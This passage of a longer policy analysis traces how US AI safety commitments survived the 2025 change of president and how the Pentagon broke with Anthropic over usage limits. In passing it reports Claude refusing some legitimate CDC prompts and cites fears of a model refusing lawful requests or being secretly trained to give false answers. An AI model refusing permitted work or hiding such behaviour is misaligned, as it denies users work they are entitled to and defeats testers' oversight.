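Between July 2023 and October 2024, Joe Biden's administration put AI safety conditions into almost every instrument a president can use without Congress. It collected voluntary commitments from companies, issued an executive order, two memos to agencies and a national security memorandum, and signed testing agreements with two labs. Donald Trump inherited all of them on 20 January 2025. Because they share a subject and a change of president, they are easier to compare than commitments as different as a vaccine contract and a uranium shipment.

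### The voluntary commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House about their generative AI models. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies agreed to *red-team* their models, which means attacking them to find dangers such as help with biological weapons. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model. The other promises included labelling AI-generated images and reporting publicly on what models can and can't do.

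The wording left the companies a lot of discretion. The July group's promises applied only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, and the September group's only to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force, which made sense while the government was moving towards regulation. Once it began moving away, the promises could in principle last indefinitely, but the White House had little interest in whether companies kept them.

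The Trump administration did not undo AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House when it rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) notes. The administration had little reason to, since the commitments cost the government nothing and the government had never set up a way to check whether companies kept them.

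Wang and colleagues checked whether the companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 companies. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it had done what it promised.

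The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, and Apple scored lowest at 13. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the promises fitted the early signers' ordinary business better. If so, the commitments mostly recorded what those companies were already doing.

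The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. This probably understates how well companies guard their weights, because some of the 16 hardly develop models at all, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it in public. The average for labelling AI-generated content, 92 percent, is inflated because many companies got full marks for making no audio or image models. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent.

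All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with a federal institute. Voluntary commitments seem to work best when the company would have acted anyway, or when someone has turned the commitment into a more specific agreement.

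The study covers only what companies had published by 31 December 2024, three weeks before Trump took office, so it can't show whether compliance survived the change of president. But the researchers have published their scores and search scripts, so others could apply the same 30 indicators to later documents and make a fair before-and-after comparison. They also suggest that companies making future commitments report after six months on what they have done.

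### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It contained the program's only legal requirements for AI companies that applied whether or not they sold to the government. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and what its red-teaming had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters. Biden imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Hegseth later threatened to use the same law against Anthropic.

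In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but hadn't finished it when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order on his first day, so the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. A finished regulation would probably have taken his officials longer to undo.

Three days later, Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise the memos it had written for Biden. The revocation hadn't cancelled those memos, which were also based on two acts of Congress.

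### The budget office memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to carry out the president's policies. Its March 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), set rules for using AI. A September 2024 memo, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18), added rules for buying it.

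The rules on use covered agency decisions that were based on AI and could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to follow a list of minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI. The rules on buying set out what agencies should demand from vendors so that the agencies could comply with the rules on use.

On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced both with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), which covers use, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), which covers buying. The table compares the main safeguards.

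| Safeguard | 2024 memos | 2025 memos | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using AI that breaks the rules | Required from 1 December 2024 | Required, with a year to document compliance | Kept |
| Test before use | Required, in realistic conditions | Required, in less detail | Kept |
| Human review and appeals | Required where practicable | Required where appropriate | Kept |
| Weigh benefits against risks | Don't use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Record both, and have an official sign to accept the risk | Weakened |
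| Discrimination | Compare results across demographic groups and reduce harmful bias | Look for possible violations of civil rights law and respond appropriately | Weakened |
| Disclosure of test results | Vendors can't forbid it | Vendors can't forbid internal disclosure | Weakened |
| Tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Let people choose a human instead | Required where practicable | Only in pilot projects, where possible | Dropped |
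| Vendor reports of serious incidents | Normally within 72 hours | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Red-teaming results for general-purpose AI | Required from vendors | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Labels on realistic AI-made images, audio and video | Required from vendors | No equivalent | Dropped |

Removing one safeguard can weaken another. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide disability benefit claims and wrongly rejects one. The 2024 rules required the agency to tell the claimant that AI was involved and how to contact it. Under the 2025 rules, the claimant can still ask for a human review, but may not know that AI was involved or that there is anything unusual to appeal.

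OMB also weakened a disclosure protection with a small edit. In 2024 it said contracts must not prohibit agencies from disclosing how they test a product or what they find. In 2025 it protected only agencies' right to disclose such results "internally", so a vendor can now ask an agency to keep a bad test result from the public.

OMB also added an exemption for pilot projects of "limited scale and duration" that the agency's chief AI officer approves, but it didn't define either limit. An agency could avoid the minimum practices for a long time by repeatedly extending a pilot, though the officer has to keep a central record of each approval.

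Some of the dropped rules had barely begun to apply. OMB told agencies to put the incident-reporting duty into contracts for AI affecting rights or safety by 1 December 2024, four months before it withdrew the rule. The requirements for red-teaming results and labels covered only contracts from solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memo, and OMB replaced the memo 11 days later. Few agencies, if any, could have awarded a new contract under those requirements. When a rule is delayed so that agencies can prepare, a new administration can cancel it before anyone depends on it.

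A clause already in a signed contract is better protected. OMB applied its 2025 buying rules to contracts resulting from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts only when an agency extended or renewed them after that date. A vendor that had agreed to report incidents within 72 hours still had to do so unless the agency released it. Even at renewal, the new rules do not stop an agency from asking for the same clause, but they no longer instruct it to, and a vendor that objects will know that.

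### Why so much of the memos survived

The White House said in a fact sheet, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, that the new memos "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction" from Biden's. But the trade publication MeriTalk found that the memo on using AI closely followed the old one.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the two versions of OMB's memo on AI use line by line. It finds that OMB cut the memo from about 14,700 words to 9,700 but kept its definition of AI, its governance structure and most of its minimum practices. Agencies still have to appoint chief AI officers and publish lists of how they use AI. OMB merged the separate categories for rights and safety into one, "high-impact AI", which covers largely the same systems. It removed election security and many uses in education from the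 list of uses it presumes to be high-impact.

Friedler worked on the original memo in Biden's White House, so she has some reason to look for a lasting legacy. But Trump's officials had at least as much reason to exaggerate the break, and the texts support Friedler and Selbst on most points, though not on discrimination. OMB removed the words "equity" and "bias" and asked agencies to look only for harms that might already be illegal. Soon afterwards, Trump took a narrower view of what is illegal, rejecting the idea that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone.

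Statutes explain part of the continuity. The AI in Government Act of 2020 told OMB to issue guidance on AI, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 repeated the instruction, so OMB could rewrite the guidance but couldn't simply withdraw it. The 2020 act also required attention to civil rights, which is probably why the new memo still mentions them. Agencies have to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036, well beyond Trump's term.

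Trump had also started the policy himself, in December 2020, when he signed Executive Order 13960. It set out nine principles for the government's use of AI and required agencies to list their AI systems. Biden never revoked the order, and Congress told OMB to draw on its principles. When Trump returned to office, his officials could more easily keep much of Biden's memo because they could say they were carrying out Trump's own order.

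Some of the same officials also returned. Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, ran White House science policy in the second. His deputy, Lynne Parker, had worked on AI in the White House under both Trump and Biden. Officials who had watched the policy develop knew its purpose and how much work starting again would take, since OMB had put its first draft out for public comment.

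Friedler and Selbst think there was a deeper reason. An agency can't turn a principle such as "safe" or "accountable" into daily work without instructions, and OMB can't write separate ones for more than 2,000 uses of AI. Any administration that wants agencies to use AI therefore needs something like these memos. This seems to explain the basic structure, but not which safeguards survived, because a government could run well with half as many.

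The rules survived on paper, but agencies had complied with them unevenly even under Biden. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 145 uses of AI that affected rights or safety. It got extensions for almost all of them and wrote thorough assessments of the rest, including a model that predicts suicide risk. The Justice Department listed 140 and asked for no extensions. It entered "None" as the key risks for every system in use that it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and is known for false alarms. A later president has little reason to repeal a rule that officials can satisfy so easily.

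### The national security memorandum

All four OMB memos exempt AI in national security systems, so they don't cover most of the cases AI labs and the Pentagon argue about. Biden tried to fill that gap with a national security memorandum on 24 October 2024. In it, he told the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI quickly. His officials published an accompanying framework of limits, which barred agencies from, among other things, removing human control from the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons.

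On his first day back in office, Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. He didn't publicly rescind the one on AI in 2025. He may have left it out of his first-day revocations because officials found it useful, especially the parts about adopting AI faster, or because nobody needed to revoke it. Agencies apply its framework largely in secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they still follow it.

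The framework was an internal government commitment that no lab had signed or could sue over. A lab that accepted looser contract terms because the framework already limited the government would have been relying on a document the president could withdraw without telling the lab.

### The AI Safety Institute

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department. Its main job was to test new models for capabilities that could threaten national security, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

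In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that promised it access to their models before and after release. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) notes that the parties hadn't published the full text, and that their announcement didn't explain what would count as a serious finding or what would happen if a lab ignored one. It argues that the agreements were still worthwhile because they gave the government practice at testing before any law required it.

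Agreements this loose depend heavily on the people who run them. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the institute from April 2024, said in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), that Congress had never authorized or funded the institute, so it ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. Its staff was always small. Stanford paid Reich's salary under a law that lets outside organizations lend people to the government.

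Reich left on 17 January 2025, three days before the inauguration. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February after about a year in the job, and a few others also chose to go. But Reich said in March that, as far as he knew, most of the people hired under Biden were still there, and no company had left the voluntary testing arrangements by the time he left. He worried more that the administration's general cuts to recently hired staff might gut the institute by accident.

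The administration's public tone was discouraging. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the organizers had pushed discussions of risk to back rooms and nearby hotels. He also reported that the American and British institutes were still working together on testing.

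In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick presented the change as a rejection of regulation, but the center would still make voluntary agreements with labs and test models for cyber and biological dangers. It would also pay more attention to foreign models. In September OpenAI and Anthropic described their ongoing work with the center, whose testers had found security flaws in their products. More testing agreements followed in 2026.

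Lutnick could make these changes on his own because Congress had not authorized the institute. Bills to do so had failed to pass in 2024, so no statute required it to perform specific duties or protected its name or budget. By contrast, Congress had required OMB to keep issuing guidance on AI. Lutnick could also have stopped the testing of American models altogether, and a lab that had built special access for the testers could have done little more than object.

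The institute had also lost a possible source of outside support. The 2024 buying rules let agencies accept its test results as part of the evidence that a general-purpose AI product was safe enough to buy. That would have given vendors a commercial reason to want the tests, and perhaps to lobby for the institute, but OMB left the provision out in 2025.

Testing probably continued because both sides still gained from it. Reich thought this was why the original deal had been easy to negotiate. A lab that lets the government test its model can say that it didn't rely only on its own tests, which may help if something goes wrong later. The government learns about weapons risks that any president would want to know about. Like the uranium trade with Russia, the arrangement benefits both sides repeatedly, in this case with each new model.

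By the same reasoning, the arrangement could fail. A lab has little reason to object while the tests are private and the results don't delay a release. If the center found a danger that required months of extra work, the lab would have a strong reason to ignore it, and the agreements announced in 2024 named no penalty. Reich also worried that the public would treat the institute's tests as a certificate of safety, although they covered only a few specific risks. A lab could then gain most of the reputational benefit without changing anything.

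### Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The institute had depended from the start on voluntary access to models, which the leading labs had agreed in 2023 to provide. Haven reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024, while OpenAI had shared models after release but may not have shared any before. Labour then promised "binding regulation" for the companies making the most powerful models and planned to put the institute's work on a legal footing. The institute survived the change of government, but Labour hadn't introduced a bill to do this by the end of 2025.

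Reich was mostly right to see the new name as a matter of branding, but the government also said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain and the United States thus narrowed their AI safety work in a similar direction within a few months of each other, even though power had moved left in Britain and right in the United States. Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, partly because it thought the text contained too little about national security.

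The British institute was better funded. Sunak's government had put £100 million into the taskforce it grew out of, while the American institute relied on leftover funds. But no act of Parliament established the British institute, so a minister could have closed it or changed its work, much as Lutnick did with the American one. Labour had also never opposed the institute, whereas Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the order that shaped Biden's AI policy. The British institute's survival is therefore weak evidence that Britain's arrangements are more durable.

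Renaming may even have helped both institutes survive, since new British ministers have often closed their predecessors' agencies. A new name is a small change that lets a minister take credit for a fresh start while the same people keep testing the same companies' models.

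## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic, July 2025 to March 2026

The Pentagon cancelled its agreement with Anthropic under the same administration that had signed it. Trump's officials signed the agreement in July 2025 and about two months later told the company to give up its limits on how the military could use Claude. By March 2026 they had cancelled the agreement and declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

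Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare predated the agreement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov since March 2025, always under a policy that included those bans. By January 2026 the policy permitted many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a filing in one of its later lawsuits, states that to the company's knowledge the Pentagon did not object when it started using Claude Gov. Officials kept expanding the relationship. In June 2025 they cleared Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work, in July they signed the two-year agreement, and in August the General Services Administration arranged to supply Claude Gov to federal agencies, Congress and the courts.

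According to Anthropic, Pentagon officials first insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, during negotiations over GenAI.mil, a platform that would give most of the Pentagon's staff access to commercial AI models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 December Hegseth launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini (Arroyo, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, 2025).

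### Who ran the Pentagon's AI office

Trump and Hegseth held their posts throughout, but the officials below them changed. The July award came from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose head then reported to Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg. On 14 August 2025 Feinberg put the office under Michael. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion", although supporters expected it to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI.

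Michael had joined the Pentagon on 20 May, two months before the agreement, but he did not yet control the office that signed it. After he took charge of that office, he read its contracts. He told Pirate Wires (2026), an online publication, that he had found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including a ban on using Claude to plan missile and bomb strikes. He set out to renegotiate with every AI supplier.

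Michael blamed Biden's officials for the terms. They signed the first deals, but Trump's officials adopted Claude Gov and made the July award, with the limits on surveillance and weapons in place.

The AI office was also losing people. Radha Plumb, its chief from April 2024, left around the time Trump took office, and her successor, Douglas Matty, arrived in April 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Matty left after eight months to work on Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the United States. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025) describes an "exodus" of senior leaders and technical staff that year. On 12 January 2026, Hegseth named Cameron Stanley, from Amazon's cloud business, as the next chief, MeriTalk reported.

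| Period | Head of the AI office | Head's superior | Dealings with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 to January 2025 | Radha Plumb | Deputy secretary | Military starts using Claude |
| January to April 2025 | No permanent head | Deputy secretary | Pentagon starts using Claude Gov |
| April to December 2025 | Douglas Matty | Deputy secretary, then Michael from 14 August | Agreement in July, demand for "all lawful uses" in September |
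| December 2025 to January 2026 | Andrew Mapes (acting) | Michael | Hegseth's memo of 9 January |
| From January 2026 | Cameron Stanley | Michael | Ultimatum, designation and removal |

The timing suggests that Michael's takeover triggered the demand, which came within weeks, well before Hegseth's memo and before the raid in Venezuela that later alarmed Pentagon leaders. But the talks over GenAI.mil came at about the same time, and a platform for three million people might have needed new terms whoever was in charge. Hegseth and Trump may not have considered the usage policy until Michael raised it, in which case they were forming a view for the first time.

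The case involved both leadership turnover and a policy reversal. The usual protection against turnover is a written record of why a condition exists, but that would probably not have helped here, because Amodei explained the reasons to Michael at length and Michael thought they were wrong.

### Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. He allowed 180 days, until 8 July, for putting "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic more than three months earlier, although Tillipman traces the conflict to this memo. The memo probably made a compromise harder, because an exception for Anthropic would now conflict with an order that covered everyone else.

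Hegseth also told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering both contract terms and the refusals and safety systems that labs build into their models. Hegseth also wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far a model behaves as people intend. Anthropic's main reason for its limit on weapons was that Claude might not behave as intended, a risk Hegseth had in effect decided to accept.

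The memo increased G, the Pentagon's gain from dropping the limits, in the test G < C + R + L. One of its seven priority projects, Agent Network, was to develop AI for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). A ban on autonomous warfare would restrict the Pentagon's use of such a system far more than its use of an office assistant. Hegseth also ordered program managers to buy systems with parts that other companies could replace quickly, which would reduce R, the cost of changing supplier.

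The same month, he made Michael the Pentagon's only chief technology officer, with six innovation organizations under him, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. Anthropic was now negotiating with someone whose authority extended far beyond the office that had signed its agreement.

### Limits that existed only on paper

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave well, running software that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and making customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov had no software that could block a use, so Anthropic could neither enforce nor monitor the military's promise to follow the policy.

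The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. A deployed model doesn't change on its own. Anthropic would have had to train a replacement to change Claude's behaviour, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers would have tested that replacement before using it.

Training can still restrict what customers do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that anyone at the agency thought the refusals were malicious. Still, the episode was a small example of the Pentagon's worry that a model might refuse a lawful request at a bad moment.

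The Pentagon spent five months trying to delete both limits, even though it could probably have broken them without Anthropic noticing. One explanation is that it expected to obey whatever it had signed. A breach would have involved thousands of staff and contractors, some bound by their own agreements with Anthropic, and one of them might have revealed it. If so, a limit that the vendor can't enforce may still restrain a large organization more than the low chance of detection suggests. Another explanation is that officials cared less about the model they had than about whether Anthropic would supply the next one.

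A dispute over a military raid showed how awkward it is to rely on a limit without a way to check it. In early January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in an operation that used software from Palantir, one of the companies supplying Claude to the military. An Anthropic executive then asked Palantir about Claude's role. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was seeking classified information and had implied it might withdraw its software if it disapproved of the answer. Anthropic called that account false and said it had held only routine technical discussions. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that Anthropic did not object to the use in question.

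Even so, Michael cited the inquiry in his official case against the company. A vendor that can't see how a customer uses its product has to ask, and after a secret raid the customer can take any question as a challenge. A usage log or an auditor with a security clearance would have made the question unnecessary.

### The Pentagon's case against vendor limits

Michael argued that he couldn't predict every exception a department of three million people would need, so no contract could list them all in advance. His first example was a night attack on a base by hundreds of drones, too many for people to shoot down, in which an AI system could aim a laser at them. He said Anthropic agreed to an exception for that. He then described a barrage of hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to respond. Golden Dome would face the same problem in orbit, where nobody could station people to find, judge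 and shoot down a missile in time.

Michael says Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon phone whenever it needed an exception. The company calls this "patently false", while Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm it. The court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But the Pentagon's argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic made the suggestion. If a contract bans a lawful act and a commander suddenly needs it to save lives, somebody has to choose between following the contract and saving the lives, and there may be no time to negotiate.

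The Pentagon's supporters also make a democratic argument, that officials who conduct a war answer to an elected president and a company's executives don't. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, grants that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that it can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael had complained more bluntly to Fortune (2026) about a company that sells AI to the Pentagon but won't "let it do Department of War things". If several suppliers each wrote their own limits, what a unit could do in battle would depend on whose model it had.

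The Pentagon also did not ask to be exempt from the law. Michael pointed to the policies and safety tests that already bind the military, and said domestic surveillance was not the military's business. He also thought Anthropic's position on data was hypocritical, since AI companies buy databases and collect text from the internet on a huge scale but objected when the Pentagon wanted to use purchased data.

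Thayer argues that a vendor's power to withhold or change an important technology is a risk in itself, so the case against Anthropic doesn't require it to be malicious. Michael worried about an outage or a refusal during a fight, and about a single rogue developer who might secretly train a model to give false answers. Anthropic can't interfere with deployed models, which addresses the first worry fairly well but does less about the second, because testers can miss behaviour that a developer has hidden.

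### Anthropic's case for keeping two limits

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On autonomous weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. In an email of 15 January, he told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and did not question the military's expertise. A manufacturer makes a similar claim when it rates a crane for ten tons. The Pentagon can reply that it tests models itself and is entitled to take the risk. The argument also concerns what Amodei called "today's technology", so Anthropic would have to give up this limit once its models were reliable enough.

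The argument about surveillance will not become outdated in that way. Government agencies can lawfully buy a lot of data about Americans, and Amodei warned that AI could combine it into a picture of most citizens' attitudes and loyalties. In his view, existing law was not written with that ability in mind. If he is right, "all lawful uses" offers little protection against mass surveillance, and better models will widen the gap between the law and what AI can do. The obvious objection is that Congress, not a government contractor, should close that gap. Amodei answered that the law had not yet "caught up" and that AI companies could see the problem first.

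Anthropic denied wanting a veto. It had already given up most of its restrictions, and Amodei knew of no case in which the rest had obstructed an operation. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and could choose another supplier, and repeatedly offered to help with the handover. A company that offers to leave is refusing a sale, which normally gives it much less power than a veto would. Refusing a sale comes close to a veto only when the buyer can't manage without the product, and in early 2026 the Pentagon feared it couldn't manage without Claude. The veto argument is therefore strongest for the months when Claude had no competitor on classified networks, and weaker with each rival the Pentagon approved.

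The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two limits before it came to depend on Claude, and later wanted to change them. Thayer's complaint about companies that become part of military systems and then insist on conditions would be convincing if Anthropic had added the limits afterwards.

### Two threats at once

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei in Washington. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

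If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would make a *supply chain risk designation*, a formal finding that a supplier threatens national security. This lets an agency exclude the supplier and its products. Congress created this power for the Pentagon in 2010 and added a similar one for federal agencies in 2018, mainly because it feared that foreign adversaries might use their equipment to spy on or sabotage American systems. Anthropic knows of only one earlier public use of the 2018 law, against a Swiss company with Russian ties. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential and make it supply Claude without the limits.

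These threats contradict each other as findings of fact, since Claude can hardly be both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. They still work well together in bargaining, because Anthropic would lose whether or not the Pentagon could replace Claude. If the Pentagon could replace it, excluding Anthropic would do the Pentagon little harm. If it couldn't, it could try to compel the company to keep supplying Claude.

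Compulsion is probably less effective against an AI lab than against a steel mill. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude, so it needed Anthropic only for support and future models. Checking whether reluctant researchers have trained the best model they could is much harder than counting tons of steel.

Exclusion threatened far more than the contract. Let K be what a lab would lose by giving up a condition, D what it would lose if the government carried out its threat, and q the chance that the government does so. The lab holds out when

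K > qD.

A lab that values its limits at $500 million would refuse to drop them if it stood to lose only a $200 million agreement. If the government threatened it with a $2 billion loss, it would refuse only if it thought the chance of the government following through was below 25 percent. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the ceiling of the July agreement. Ordinary termination for convenience puts far less pressure on a supplier. Anthropic refused anyway, so it either valued the two limits very highly or doubted that the measures would last.

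### What dependence did to each side

Michael has described a "whoa moment" after the Maduro raid, when he told Hegseth how badly the Pentagon would suffer if Claude stopped working in the next conflict. Ma reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (2026) that Claude had until recently been the only model the Pentagon allowed in classified settings. Michael said that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" and that its rivals had been slower to send engineers to work with customers. The four awards of 2025 had therefore made the market for classified work look more competitive than it was.

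A supplier that is hard to replace should be able to keep its conditions on use, and for some time Anthropic did. The Pentagon negotiated from September to February while using Claude under the old limits. But the same dependence made every disagreement with Anthropic look dangerous, and once Pentagon leaders noticed it, they began reducing it. Michael approached OpenAI, brought xAI onto classified networks and tried to do the same for Google. He told an interviewer that he wanted all the labs on "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy. Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced a deal built around "any lawful use". A lab that relies on being hard to replace should expect this protection to weaken, possibly quite fast.

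Anthropic's remaining bargaining power came from its future models. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and a static copy of Claude would soon fall behind. Amodei's offers to help with a handover are good evidence that he wasn't seeking a veto, but they probably weakened his bargaining position because they made it easier for the Pentagon to leave Anthropic. The Pentagon may not have relied on these offers. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

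### The break

On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Most had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon and others that relied on it had six months. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime.

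About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He was demanding services from the company while excluding it, and he had not invoked the Defense Production Act.

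Agencies outside the dispute obeyed within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of working with it. The Pentagon cancelled the July agreement.

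The formal justification came after the announcement, in a four-page memo of 2 March. In it, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. He wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on limits beyond the law, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract that morning, writing, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and the military kept using it in the war with Iran.

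Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March. A California judge blocked them on 26 March, but by late September courts had reached opposite results under the two supply chain laws, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The March order left the Pentagon free to replace Claude lawfully, and Anthropic had not asked the court to make the Pentagon keep using it.

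## The "any lawful use" contracts of 2026

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Trump and Hegseth excluded Anthropic, and published parts of the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI said its contract protected both limits Anthropic had fought for, even though it had accepted the "any lawful use" standard.

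The negotiations took only a few days. Tillipman reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Tillipman also points out that OpenAI didn't say what type of agreement it had signed. The company published only extracts, and an unpublished clause could change how the published ones work.

### What a new secretary or a new legal opinion could change

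Almost every limit in the published text refers to a law or policy outside the contract. A new Secretary of Defense could rewrite some of those policies. Government lawyers could also issue an opinion reinterpreting an existing law, often in secret and without a court's involvement.

| Published limit | Under a new secretary | Under a new legal opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Use for "all lawful purposes", in line with operational requirements and safety protocols | The secretary can rewrite the requirements and protocols | More uses can count as lawful |
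| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or policy requires human control | The secretary can drop the policy | Lawyers can decide that no rule requires human control |
| Testing of AI in autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 | The 2023 testing rule may survive, because the contract cites it by date | Lawyers can treat the citation as mere description |
| Handling of private information follows listed surveillance laws | The secretary can rewrite the Pentagon directives on the list | Lawyers can reinterpret any law on the list |
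| No intentional domestic surveillance (added in March) | Officials can present a program as foreign intelligence | Lawyers can read "intentionally" narrowly |
| No use by intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | The secretary needs a new agreement with OpenAI | Little changes, unless lawyers redefine which offices count |

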